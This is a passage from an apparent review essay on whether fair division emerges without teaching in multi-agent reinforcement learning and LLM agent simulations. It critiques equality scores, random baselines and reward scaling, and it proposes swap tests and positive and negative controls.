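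Johanson and colleagues acknowledge that human societies rely on a system of conventions and institutions, including private property, to make exchange this dependable. They say that the automatic swap sidesteps the question of how such a system could arise, and that they could not have made progress without it. They still got results that nobody had programmed in. Prices moved with supply and demand as economics textbooks predict, and some agents became merchants, buying fruit where it was cheap and selling it where it was expensive.

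A price can also look fair for reasons that have little to do with fairness. If the apple growers and banana growers are in symmetric positions, that symmetry alone favours a price of about one apple per banana. If the designers then make apples more plentiful, the price of apples is likely to fall, even though each grower works as hard as before.

### When cooperation leaves some agents out

Reputation helps when agents rarely meet the same partner twice. An agent that helps others earns a good reputation, and strangers then help it, which researchers call indirect reciprocity. Smit and Santos (2024) studied this in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, using a population of otherwise identical agents split into groups of 90 and 10 per cent. In each interaction, a donor could give up 1 unit of payoff to give a recipient 5, and observers then labelled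 the donor good or bad under a fixed social norm.

Four well-known norms differ only in how they judge two of the four possible acts.

| What the donor does | Shunning | Stern judging | Image scoring | Simple standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good agent | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good agent | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad agent | Bad | Bad | Good | Good |
| Refuses a bad agent | Bad | Good | Bad | Good |

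A society can also use one norm within groups and another between groups. Because each norm fills in four entries, there are 16 possible norms for each kind of dealing and 256 combinations. Smit and Santos examined which strategies were stable under each combination. They measured cooperation as the chance that a donor helps, and fairness as the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group.

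Norms that ignored group membership led to high fairness but not necessarily to much cooperation. Some discriminatory norms supported a society in which majority agents helped only one another and minority agents helped nobody. Because 90 per cent of agents are in the majority, the donor and recipient both belong to it in 81 per cent of interactions (0.9 × 0.9), so donors help at that rate, leaving errors aside. The minority earns nothing and fairness is 0, but a researcher who reported only the cooperation rate would describe this society as a success.

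However, some discriminatory norms supported both high cooperation and high fairness, because agents could settle on strategies that ignored group membership. The majority also had much more influence than the minority. If majority members always refused to help, cooperation within the minority was also unstable, but a minority that always refused did not have the same effect on the majority.

Smit and Santos then trained 50 independent Q-learners, 45 of them in the majority group, under chosen norms. Even when help was worth 10 times what the helper gave up, the learners often failed to reach fair cooperation under norms that could sustain it in theory, though stern judging worked well. When help was worth less, success depended heavily on how many agents began with Q-values that favoured the best strategy for the society. Their shorter paper, *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent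 Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity* (2024), reports that stern judging within groups and image scoring between them could lead to fair cooperation, but often only the majority benefited.

These learners work out how to act under a norm that somebody else chooses. Smit and Santos say explicitly that they impose the norms and let strategies develop under them. The world also supplies labels of "good" and "bad", which every agent knows and which are wrong only about 1 per cent of the time. Letting agents learn the norm itself is harder. Smit and Santos describe an earlier attempt by Anastassacos and colleagues, in which sustained cooperation depended on adding a form of self-play and agents that did not learn.

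### Human fairness had an ecology too

Defenders of such experiments can reply, as they do about payoffs, that human fairness also arose under particular conditions. Johanson and colleagues note that natural environments are a tiny fraction of all possible environments and may have properties that encourage agents to explore and innovate. Removing everything that resembles human life might therefore also remove the conditions that make discovery possible.

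A finding that fairness appears under certain conditions can therefore be informative, but only if the researcher states those conditions and they are common. Many social animals meet the same individuals repeatedly and can tell them apart. Mandal and colleagues cite evidence of a sense of fairness in coyotes and ravens, which at least suggests that the relevant conditions are not unique to people. Automatic swaps and almost always accurate public records of everyone's conduct are much rarer. If agents needed either to develop fairness, the result would be better evidence about societies with working institutions than about capable learners in general.

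It also matters how much of the result is already built into the conditions. Learning that agents split food evenly whenever they can recognise one another and refuse to deal would be much more interesting than learning that they do so when the world rewards them for punishing uneven splits. In Harvest, agents can hit either greedy or restrained agents with the beam, and they have to learn which are worth hitting. In the berry experiment, agents are rewarded for hitting an agent that wears the mark. Harvest therefore leaves the agents more to discover, though its designers still had punishment among people in mind when they added the beam.

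### Agents that have read about fairness

Johanson and colleagues imagined connecting 100 agents in a simulated world to a large language model so that they could talk. They doubted this would set off a burst of innovation unless the world also gave the agents reasons to innovate. Such agents would also be a problem for a test of untaught fairness, because the language model would already have learned from its training text what people think of sharing and cheating.

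In *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate a prehistoric hunter-gatherer society. The agents, whose design is called MoRE, gather plants, hunt, share food, send messages, reproduce, rob and fight, and they die if their health runs out. Each run began with two agents of each of four moral types. Universal agents help anyone and harm nobody, even when exploited. Reciprocal agents help those who treat them well, and kin-focused agents help only their relatives. Selfish agents reproduce but don't look after their offspring.

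The prompt assigns each agent its type, and a later step has the agent check whether it is being "faithful to my moral type". Zhou and colleagues accept that individual agents are therefore following instructions. They claim emergence only at the population level, in which types survive. The table gives the number of runs in which each type had living members at the end.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
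|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to coordinate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Over all 20 runs, universal agents survived in 12 and selfish agents in 4. Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation and mutual help are the main drivers of survival. Under scarcity, reciprocal agents survived in one more run than universal agents, but most settings had only four runs.

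The design of the world also favours this conclusion. Newborn agents have very little health and usually need food from their parents, but the researchers define selfish parents as giving none, so the definition itself puts selfish lineages at a serious disadvantage. Hunting is hard enough to encourage agents to team up, and each agent learns from the environment who its parents and offspring are. The template for agents' memories of a hunt includes an entry for a "fairness judgement", so the agents don't have to discover that fairness is something to consider.

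The training text also makes the population-level results hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues report that selfish agents attacked one another. They call this self-purging and attribute it to reasoning about competitors. That may be right, but a language model told to play a selfish character can also draw on the many stories in which selfish characters turn on each other, and the results fit either explanation.

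Zhou and colleagues repeated the main setting with two other models, Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-K2.5, and kin-focused agents came out ahead most often with all three. This is useful evidence that the result does not depend on one model. But all three learned from human writing, so they may agree because of what they learned in common, as people raised in one culture may.

The same problem affects comparisons with theory. In the 2025 version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues say that the patterns echo well-known theories in social science and that this provides "external validation" for the simulations. If the model has read those theories, or texts that repeat them, we should expect some resemblance whether or not the simulated society works as the theories describe. The 2026 version lists weak spatial reasoning and the absence of sexual selection among its limitations, but not the models' exposure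 to human text.

### Familiar games in disguise

The ultimatum game is a particularly poor test for language models because people have written so much about it. A model could make near-even offers and refuse low ones, as people often do, simply by recalling the human results. Sad or disgusted people reject unfair offers more often, and most of the language models tested in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) shifted in the same direction when researchers induced those emotions. The paper suggests that this consistency may come from how well the training data covers the game.

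Researchers can check for recall by changing the game so that the familiar answer is wrong. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models this way. In the altered version, with 100 points to divide, a responder that refuses an offer gets 40 points instead of nothing, so it should refuse 37 and accept 45, regardless of any preference about unequal divisions.

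Offers between 30 and 40 are the informative ones. People tend to refuse offers below about a third of the total, so a responder that copied them would accept 37. Bin Tareaf gave all 12 models the same set of offers, from 10 to 50. Only R1-Distill, the one model trained specifically for reasoning, had its threshold where the new payoffs required. It refused offers of 37 or less in more than 95 per cent of games. Qwen3-32B had no clear threshold in the ordinary game but had one at 30 in the altered game, where it accepted 33 and 37 even though refusing would have earned it 40. Bin Tareaf considers this the clearest case of a remembered threshold.

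Memory does not explain all the failures. One model accepted every offer in both versions, including offers of 10 when refusing would have earned it 40, which people don't do. Some of the models seem to have been bad at the task. Their behaviour was also fragile in other games. In the prisoner's dilemma, reversing the order in which the prompt listed two actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. These were fairly small models that ran on a single consumer graphics card, and stronger ones may well follow altered payoffs more reliably. That would show that they can work out which choice earns more, but not that they learned fairness without being taught it.

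Seven of the 12 models offered between 47 and 51 per cent on average, closer to an even split than the human average of 40 per cent that Bin Tareaf used for comparison. Perhaps these offers reflect what people say about fair division more than what people do, although the study did not test this.

Researchers can also disguise a game by giving it a new story and renaming the actions while keeping the payoffs the same. The proposer might become a captain dividing salvage, and the responder a diver who can sink all of it. If offers then fall sharply, the model was probably relying on the game's name or usual wording. If they stay near half, the model may have recognized the game anyway, or it may have learned from human writing that people who find something together should share it, a general habit that it would bring to any story.

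Another of Bin Tareaf's experiments shows how a shared habit can look like a negotiated agreement. Twenty-four agents met in random pairs and tried to settle on one name from a list of ten. Conventions formed quickly, apparently with little negotiation. When Bin Tareaf showed each agent the list in a different order, seven of eight models still reached agreement in every run but took roughly 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. He concludes that the agents had a shared preference among the names as well as some ability to negotiate. Agents running on one model could likewise agree on an even split because each favours it before they meet.

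### What filtering can and cannot remove

A more ambitious approach would be to remove moral content from the text used to train a language model. A filter could remove descriptions of the ultimatum game, moral philosophy, religious teaching, advice columns and explicit statements about what people deserve. The researchers would also have to skip the later stage of training in which people rate a model's answers, since raters tend to reward considerate ones. A model trained this way could not simply repeat the human results or a moral rule it had read.

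An agent trained on filtered text would still learn a good deal about fairness from passages that no reasonable filter would catch. In a school arithmetic problem, Anna and Ben might share 12 apples, and the student has to work out how many each gets. The answer is 6 only if sharing means dividing equally, so the problem teaches a norm without using a moral word. Recipes divide a dish into equal portions, the rules of board games give players equal turns, and divorce settlements and partnership agreements record how people actually split things. Ordinary words such as "steal", "cheat", "owe" and "greedy" carry moral judgements.

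A broader filter would remove more of this, but if it took out every passage in which people divide, promise, compete or complain, the training text would contain very little about dealing with others. The model might then fail to share because it lacked the ability to interpret the situation. An uneven filter could also introduce a new bias. If it deleted condemnations of theft but kept reports of successful thefts, the training text would show people stealing without anyone objecting.

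Someone also has to decide what counts as moral text, and that decision depends on a human view of morality. A filter built around harm and rights might leave in material about purity, loyalty or respect for elders, which many people regard as central to morality. Comparing models trained with and without the filter could still show how much of their fairness came from the removed material, but any fairness left over might come from the remaining text rather than the model's own discovery.

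To keep human writing out completely, researchers have to start from randomly initialized networks instead of pretrained language models, as Köster and colleagues and Johanson and colleagues did. But agents that start this way need much more help from their environment. A language model trained on text about barter can propose a swap at its first attempt. The agents in Fruit Market didn't learn to trade until the designers built swapping into the environment.

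## How is fairness recognised in the results?

An agent that starts from a random network and learns to divide apples can't explain its choices, so researchers have to recognise fairness from records of what the agents did and earned. Most use a single score to measure how equally earnings are distributed. That score can be high even when every agent is failing or acting at random, and it depends on the scale of the rewards and the period over which the researcher adds up earnings.

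### The usual score

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, introduced the score for a game much like Harvest. They based it on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N × Σᵢ Rᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is what agent i earned in an episode and N is the number of agents. The double sum adds the earnings gap between every pair of agents, counting each pair twice.

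Suppose five agents earn 40, 40, 40, 40 and 0. Four pairs have a gap of 40, and the double sum counts each pair twice, so it comes to 320. The total earned is 160, and 320/(2 × 5 × 160) is 0.2, which gives a score of 0.8. Five idle agents that each collect one apple by chance have no gaps between them, so they score 1.0.

| Earnings of the five agents | Total | Equality | Total × equality | Nash welfare | Nash welfare, shift of 5 |
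|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 5 | 1.0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 24 each | 120 | 1.0 | 120 | 24 | 29 |
| 40, 40, 40, 40, 0 | 160 | 0.8 | 128 | 18.5 | 29.6 |
| 160, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 160 | 0.2 | 32 | 1.8 | 10.7 |

The equality score has some awkward properties even on its own. If no agent's earnings are negative, its minimum is 1/N, reached when one agent takes everything. With two agents it therefore runs from 0.5 to 1, and a score of 0.75 for earnings of 9 and 3 is halfway between the worst and best possible scores. Giving every agent 100 extra points would raise the score in the third row from 0.8 to 0.95 without any change in behaviour. Fines can push the score out of its range. In the games of Hughes and colleagues, a fine takes 50 points from its target, and if one of two agents finishes with 40 and the other with −30, the formula gives −2.5.

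Because equality alone is not enough, some researchers combine it with the total reward. Jaques and colleagues, in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), multiplied the two. They had noticed that groups in Harvest did very well when one agent never learned to pick apples, because the others then had less competition. They left such runs out of their main results, as Hughes and colleagues had done. That is reasonable in a study of how to raise cooperation, but in a test of untaught fairness it would remove exactly the runs in which an agent ended up with nothing, making the learners look more equal than they were.

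Multiplying doesn't solve the problem either, because it fixes how much equality can be traded for wealth. In the table, the group with one destitute member scores higher than the group in which everyone earned 24. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) reports the total, the lowest earner's return and a form of Nash welfare, calculated by adding 1 to each agent's earnings, taking the geometric mean and subtracting 1. In one of its three games, it also adds 5 to each agent's earnings first. On this measure, 24 each scores clearly higher than four 40s and a zero without the extra 5, but lower with it. It seems safer to report the lowest earner's return separately, as *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) does alongside the Gini index.

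Equal earnings can also hide unequal work. If five agents in Cleanup each eat 40 apples but one of them does all the cleaning, they still score 1.0. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) therefore applies the same kind of score to the labour each agent puts in. Guo and colleagues count particular actions in each game, such as how many coins of its own colour an agent collects, because they argue that returns can't fully describe behaviour. In the unequal version of Harvest, Demir and colleagues found that low and high earners under social value orientation fired their beams equally often. They could tell that the low earners were aiming at the high earners only from the time each group spent out of the game.

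### What random agents score

Suppose two agents compete for one apple per round, and each gets it with probability one half. Their average equality score is about 0.88 after 10 rounds, 0.96 after 100 and above 0.99 after 10,000. The score rises with the length of the experiment even though the agents have learned nothing. A reported score of 0.96 is therefore weak evidence of learned fairness until the researcher has scored random agents in the same game for the same number of rounds.

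The same goes for measures of restraint, since someone who looked only at how many apples a group collected could mistake incompetence or fighting for restraint. When Perolat and colleagues began training, their agents wandered at random and picked apples when they happened on them. The orchard stayed healthy, and the group's total was close to the highest it ever reached. As the agents learned to find apples, they stripped the orchard, and at the low point they collected fewer than half as many as they had when wandering at random. The total later recovered, mainly because the agents had learned to knock one another out of the game for 25 steps at a time, which left fewer of them picking.

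In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) criticise fairness scores in detail along these lines. In their game, several agents race for a jar of honey in each episode. An agent that arrives alone gets 100 points. If some but not all arrive together, each of them gets a small fixed share, and if all arrive together, nobody gets anything. The group does best by taking turns. Each agent is an independent Q-learner with its own table and is rewarded only for its own honey.

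*Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), by the same team, compares the learners with random agents. In the table below, fairness is the average agent's earnings divided by the top earner's. The turn-taking score covers every stretch of n consecutive episodes, where n is the number of agents, and is 1 if each agent wins exactly once in every stretch.

| Agents | Fairness: learners | Fairness: random | Share of honey: learners | Share of honey: random | Turn-taking: learners | Turn-taking: random |
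|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.490 | 0.972 | 0.666 | 0.818 | 0.315 | 0.486 |
| 3 | 0.921 | 0.972 | 0.517 | 0.866 | 0.134 | 0.359 |
| 5 | 0.963 | 0.954 | 0.457 | 0.727 | 0.059 | 0.243 |
| 8 | 0.993 | 0.893 | 0.402 | 0.526 | 0.025 | 0.147 |

With two agents, one learner monopolised the jar and the fairness score picked this up. With eight, the learners were almost perfectly equal, and more equal than random agents, while collecting less honey and taking turns far worse. This is the case of the five idle agents in a real experiment. (Part of the difference in fairness may come from the length of the runs, since the random agents played 10,000 episodes and the eight learners about 175,000.)

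Papadopoulos and colleagues anticipated the suspicion that the turn-taking score was designed to make the learners look bad, so they tested it on sequences they had built by hand, where a perfect rotation scored 1. They also calculated the expected score for random agents from probability theory, and the simulations agreed. They don't claim that all learners would fail in this game, although a deep Q-network did about as badly as the table-based learners in a three-agent test.

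A score can also hide exclusion. One common measure divides the lowest earnings by the highest but leaves out agents that earned nothing, so shutting an agent out doesn't lower it. If every agent always rushes the jar, all earnings are zero and the ratio is undefined. A researcher who decided to count equal shares as fair would then have to give the group a perfect score, even though no agent earned anything.

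Random choices can score best on fairness in other settings too. In *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents had to travel to separate goals. Agents trained with randomly assigned goals had the highest fairness score, even though they failed to reach all the goals.

### How long the researcher counts

In the ultimatum game of Zheng and colleagues, where the proposer could offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, the equality score depends on how many rounds are counted. An accepted low offer leaves the proposer with 0.7 and the responder with 0.3, a score of 0.8 for that round. But in the main experiment the players swapped roles after every round. After two rounds of low offers, each has earned 0.7 once and 0.3 once, an average of 0.5 a round, and the score is 1.0. Over each two-round cycle, a pair that always makes low offers earns the same as a pair that always splits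 evenly.

If the roles were fixed, the same low offers would score 0.8 indefinitely. The agents behaved much the same in either case, so a researcher who looked only at earnings would report different levels of equality for the same behaviour. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by counting offers and minimum demands.

It is debatable whether low offers are unfair when the roles alternate. A player that accepts 0.3 in one round will keep 0.7 in the next, and the same terms apply to its partner, so the arrangement treats them alike. But an agent that needs more than 0.3 in every round could starve under it.

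Totals also don't show the order of wins. Suppose two agents, A and B, compete for a prize worth 1 in each of eight rounds. The winning sequences ABABABAB and AAAABBBB both give each agent four wins. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, A's four early wins in the second sequence are worth 3.44 at the start, while B's four later wins are worth only 2.26. Agents trained with that discount factor would prefer the early wins, even though the totals are equal.

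Measuring fairness over a shorter window isn't always better. Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, put four agents on a small grid where a single spot gave 1 point per step to whichever agent stood on it. When each agent pursued only its own reward, the luckiest averaged 0.88 points per step and the unluckiest 0. One agent collected nearly all the reward within an episode, but totals over many episodes might well have come out roughly equal, because all four agents used the same weights and the spot moved between episodes. Whether the split within an episode is unfair depends on whether an episode is more like a morning's work or a lifetime, and the simulation doesn't specify which.

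Averaging each agent's earnings over separate training runs is harder to defend. Suppose agent A earns 90 and agent B earns 10 in half the runs, and the reverse happens in the other half. Averaging the earnings first gives each agent 50 and a score of 1.0. Scoring each run and then averaging the scores gives 0.6. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* computes its measures separately for each run, using each agent's average return over many episodes. This distinguishes groups that rotate a costly job from groups in which the same agent always does it.

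### Points on different scales

All these scores compare one agent's reward with another's, and the designer chose both scales. Suppose A and B divide ten apples, and the designer gives A one point per apple and B three points per apple. If A gets x apples, it earns x points and B earns 3(10 − x) points.

If A gets a of the 10 apples, equal points require a = 3(10 − a), so A gets 7.5 apples and B gets 2.5. Giving B everything produces the largest total points. The Nash bargaining solution instead maximises the product of what the two players gain compared with having no deal. If both get nothing without a deal, the product is 3a(10 − a), which is largest when a is 5. Replacing the 3 with any other positive number would not change this.

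| Rule | Apples for A and B | Points for A and B | Equality score | Equality score if B gets 1 point per apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal points | 7.5 and 2.5 | 7.5 and 7.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Nash bargaining | 5 and 5 | 5 and 15 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Largest total | 0 and 10 | 0 and 30 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last column shows what happens when the designer divides B's reward by three. If B cares only about its own apples, its best policy is the same as before, because any policy that earned more at 3 points per apple also earns more at 1 point (though a neural network might learn faster or slower with smaller rewards). Even if the agents behave exactly as before, the division that scored 1.0 now scores 0.75, and the one that scored 0.75 now scores 1.0.

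Economic theorists have long doubted whether one person's satisfaction can be measured against another's. Such comparisons are harder to justify for artificial agents. One can at least argue that an apple matters more to a hungry person, but an agent's reward is a number that ranks its policies, and the designer could have multiplied it by a thousand without changing the ranking. Demir and colleagues propose rescaling each agent's earnings by its own range, but this replaces one choice of scale with another.

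Counting apples instead of points avoids the arbitrary multiplier, and it is probably the best option when all the agents want the same thing. It doesn't help much when A eats apples and B eats bananas, because someone still has to decide how many apples a banana is worth. The Nash solution needs no such decision because it doesn't depend on the scale of each agent's rewards, but it does depend on their bargaining power, through what each would get without a deal. If A would get 2 points without a deal and B none, the product to be maximised becomes (a − 2) × 3(10 − a), and A's share rises from 5 apples to 6.

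### Fairness, power and habit

A good score at the end of training doesn't show why the agents divide things as they do. Two agents could split ten apples evenly because they are equally strong bargainers, out of habit, or because they have learned to prefer equal shares. A researcher has to change the situation to find out which.

| Change after training | Bargaining power predicts | Habit predicts | Equal sharing predicts |
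|---|---|---|---|
| The partner can no longer refuse or retaliate | The proposer keeps nearly everything | Even splits continue until learning erodes them | Even splits continue |
| A gets 4 out of 10 if there is no deal, B gets 0 | A keeps 7 | A keeps 5 at first | A keeps 5 |
| A new game with different actions | Sharing where the partner has power | No particular pattern | Equal sharing again |

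The 7 in the second row comes from the Nash solution, which gives A the 4 it would get without a deal, plus half of the remaining 6. Some people would call that fair as well, since each side gains 3 from the deal, so the row is informative only if the researcher has said beforehand which kind of fairness is being tested. The researcher should also check whether an even split is only a convention, by pairing each agent with one from another training run. If the original two split evenly only because they had adjusted to each other, the new pairings should disrupt the even split.

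The first row also shows how easily an experimenter could mistake habit for fairness. Consider a proposer with the settings of Zheng and colleagues, a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, that always proposes and has settled on even splits. It values an even offer at 0.5/(1 − 0.9), or 5. It values a low offer at 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, because its partner would refuse and the even splits would then resume. If the partner now has to accept everything, but the proposer still sees it demanding half, a low offer becomes worth 0.7 + 4.5, or 5.2. Each attempt moves the proposer's estimate only a tenth of the way to that value, so the estimate takes 12 attempts to pass 5. Since the proposer tries a low offer about once in 300 rounds, it will keep offering half for about 3,600 rounds.

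An experimenter who stopped after 1,000 rounds would have found an agent that shares equally with a helpless partner, but after 10,000 rounds the sharing would probably be gone. If the experimenter switched learning off, the agent would keep sharing indefinitely, because its table doesn't record whether a partner can refuse. The most informative test is therefore the one in the third row, which switches learning off and uses a game unlike the ones in training, so the agent has no obvious habitual action to repeat.

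Few tests seem to give trained agents a new division problem. Several experiments vary how much power agents have, but most train agents from scratch under the new conditions. Perolat and colleagues gave only one of twelve agents the beam that removes others from the game. That agent learned to hold a territory and keep the others out, and it collected more apples than they did while moving around a smaller part of the map. In other runs, inequality was higher on maps whose layout let agents exclude one another. The learning rule and the reward were the same in every case, which suggests that any equality these agents showed elsewhere arose because no single agent could dominate.

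*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) comes closer to a transfer test, because the same six language models managed a shared resource as equals in one game and under unequal power in three others. Each setting had five simulation runs. The measures included how often and how long the group survived, its total payoff and its efficiency. Averaged over the models, results were between 29 and 86.7 per cent worse under unequal power, depending on the measure and the game. The models had been trained on a great deal of text about sharing, but this didn't carry over well to games with a dominant player. However, the measures mostly reflect how the whole group fared, and a game with a leader may also be harder to play well, so not all of the drop can be counted as lost fairness.

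There is less evidence on partners that cannot retaliate. In the two-room game of Hughes and colleagues, where the partner had no way to respond, agents rewarded only for their own apples gave none away. The payoff-only proposers of Zheng and colleagues, whose partners could refuse, mostly offered half when they learned slowly and valued the future. The comparison is loose because the games and learning algorithms differed, but the results are consistent with even offers depending on the partner's power to refuse. A cleaner comparison would remove that power from the partners of proposers that offer half, then record how long the proposers keep doing so.

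## What would a clean experiment look like?

Removing a partner's power to refuse would show whether equal offers depend on that power, but a clean experiment also has to deal with any network the agents share, any narrow limit on the possible offers, and any score that makes the results look fairer than they are. One way to design it is to start with two agents dividing 10 apples and make each design choice in turn.

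### Separate learners, paid for their own apples

Each agent gets its own network, random starting weights and store of experience. This removes the symmetry that makes copies of one network earn the same on average, and it stops changes to one agent from also changing its partner. The agents also need separate random numbers, because networks that start and explore alike can develop in the same way.

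Each agent earns one point for each apple it gets, and its partner's apples don't affect its reward. The agents also don't see one another's earnings, because a display of everyone's totals would give them the comparison that fairness requires. A researcher can test whether the display matters by adding it as a separate condition. Even without the display, a responder that is offered 3 apples and knows there are 10 could work out that the proposer will keep 7, so the researcher also has to decide whether agents know the total number of apples.

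The learning rate and the discount factor need the same care. In Zheng and colleagues' ultimatum game, changing either one could turn a mostly fair result into a mostly unfair one, so researchers who adjust these settings until the agents divide things fairly have chosen the result. They could instead tune each learner on a task with nothing to divide, such as foraging alone, and then draw each agent's discount factor at random from the values that worked, so that the two players aren't always equally patient.

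### A generator of games

A result from a single game may hold only for that game. The experiment therefore draws its games from a generator, a program that sets the rules at random within stated ranges. The generator varies who proposes, what each agent gets if there is no deal, whether the responder can refuse, whether the pair will meet again and which divisions are on offer. Some of the games must give an agent no advantage for being fair. For example, an agent dividing apples with a stranger that can't refuse and won't meet it again gets the most by keeping them all.

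Suppose the pot is always 10, the responder can refuse, and the generator draws each player's no-deal payoff separately from 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Under the Nash bargaining solution, each player takes its no-deal payoff plus half of what remains. A's share is then

5 + (A's no-deal payoff − B's no-deal payoff)/2

Selfish bargainers of this kind split evenly only when their no-deal payoffs match, which happens in 5 of the 25 combinations. Agents that share equally regardless of power would do so in all 25.

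The useful measure is how much A's share rises with each extra apple of no-deal advantage. It rises by half an apple for the selfish bargainers and not at all for the equal sharers. A's average share doesn't distinguish the two groups, because A is the stronger player as often as B is, so its average is 5 in both cases.

The mix of games also affects what agents learn. If an even split earns an agent the most reward in nine games out of ten, agents that can't tell the games apart may well learn to split evenly in all of them. The researchers should report how often an even split was the selfish choice in training.

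Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (multi-agent reinforcement learning), recommend tuning learners on one sample of environments and testing them on another from the same source. They also note that generated environments can make research less precise. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that random problems tend not to resemble the ones researchers care about. A sensible precaution is to report results both for the whole sample and separately for recognisable kinds of game, such as games between equal partners that meet often or between strangers that can't refuse.

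### The swap test

Even with separate learners and varied games, agents may settle on an equal split because of where the designer put it. The swap test replaces the equal split with another ratio, such as 60:40, and keeps everything else fixed. If agents settle on the replacement just as readily, the design produced the result. The agents may still have learned something, such as holding out against low offers, but the designer chose the ratio they held out for.

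An experiment could rerun the game by Zheng and colleagues with offers of 0.3, 0.6 or 0.8, replacing the even split with 0.6. Their boundary formula contains payoffs and a discount factor but no comparison of shares, which is a reason to expect nothing special at 0.5.

The researcher should try replacement values on both sides of half and look for a peak, because changing the ratio also changes the incentives. A proposer that offers 0.6 keeps less than one that offers 0.5, so it may resist for purely selfish reasons. The percentages below are invented to show two possible results.

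| Middle offer | Choose it if half is not special | Choose it if half is special |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 95% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 85% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 55% |

In the first case, the rate at 0.5 is exactly the average of its neighbours. In the second, the neighbours average 57.5 per cent and the rate at 0.5 is 27.5 points higher. A smooth trend can curve, so a real test would use more values, including some close to 0.5.

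Changing the menu can't detect an even split that comes from equal bargaining power. To test for that, the experimenter has to change the no-deal payoffs. Suppose A's no-deal payoff is now 2 apples higher than B's. If the agents move to 6 for A and 4 for B as readily as they moved to 5 each, bargaining power probably explains both splits.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) came close to a swap test in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, an earlier account of the berry experiment. They point out that a taboo on poisonous berries and a taboo on harmless ones are equivalent for agents that haven't learned how the poison works. The agents' success in enforcing a rule was therefore not evidence that the rule was good. But the environment supplied both rules, whereas in a swap test for fairness the agents must be free to reach the replacement or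 not.

Language models need a different kind of swap because their training text already contains the human answer. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) invented 48 arbitrary norms, such as writing "brimble" in place of "because". A newcomer to a group of agents had to follow the group's norm before the others would share their reasoning on difficult test questions. The norms were unlikely to appear in any training text, so a newcomer that followed one had probably learned it from the group. Researchers could use this method to study fairness by placing a newcomer among agents that always divide 60:40.

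In their experiments, newcomers with only a memory of past rounds mostly failed to learn the norms. Newcomers with an added component for inferring norms did better, but they also copied quirks that the group didn't enforce, even when the researchers penalised the copying. This may be a problem for such a test, because a newcomer that splits evenly among even splitters may also be copying a habit.

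### Agents that should pass and agents that should fail

A positive control is a run in which fairness is known to be present. The researcher can create one by giving agents the Fehr–Schmidt guilt penalty with a weight of 0.6, which is enough to make an even split the best move. With these agents, A's share should stop rising with its no-deal advantage. If A's measured share still rises by half an apple for each apple of advantage, either the measure or the training is at fault.

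A mixed population is a harder test of the measure. If a quarter of the pairs consist of guilty agents and the rest are selfish, the average rise should fall from 0.5 to 0.375. A measure that can't detect this drop might also miss a modest amount of fairness that agents discovered by themselves.

Zhang and colleagues' agents would make a convenient positive control, because the researcher can raise the weight on fairness gradually. The most suitable version is the one in which the proposer sees only its own last offer, because payoff-only agents settle on the low offer there and an improvement would be easy to see. The researcher should also check that the agents are agreeing on a division, since a refusal earns the fairness bonus too.

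Positive controls should also take the later tests, including any unfamiliar game played with learning switched off. If agents trained to be fair can't play fairly in the new game, the test is too hard for us to learn much from the other agents' results.

Negative controls are runs in which there is no fairness to discover. The obvious example is a run with random agents. Patterson and colleagues recommend random baselines for reinforcement learning in general, along with "oracle" baselines that have information the learner lacks.

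Another negative control stops the agents from affecting each other, as in the two fenced gardens, where a sound measure should detect no fairness. The researcher can also pair a learner with a recording of a partner from another run. The learner still meets offers and refusals, but nothing it does can change them. If it learns to share equally anyway, the sharing didn't come from the two agents adjusting to each other. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes a similar check in economics and political science, the placebo test, which looks for an association that should be absent if the design's assumptions hold.

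Epidemiologists have long used negative controls, and some of their advice applies here. *Negative controls and how to use them* recommends stating in advance where a bias would come from and which direction it would take. *Negative controls* warns that a control can look normal because two biases cancel. With random agents, for instance, adding up many rounds raises the equality score, while a starting place nearer the orchard lowers it. These biases might cancel in the control but not once the agents have learned, so it is safer to run a separate control for each.

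### Thirty-two combinations

The controls show whether the measure works. The researcher has to switch design features on and off to find out how much each one contributes. Five candidates for testing are a guilt penalty in the reward, a shared network, a display of everyone's earnings, equal no-deal payoffs, and the partner's power to refuse. Comparing measures requires no extra runs, because the researcher can apply several scores to the same records.

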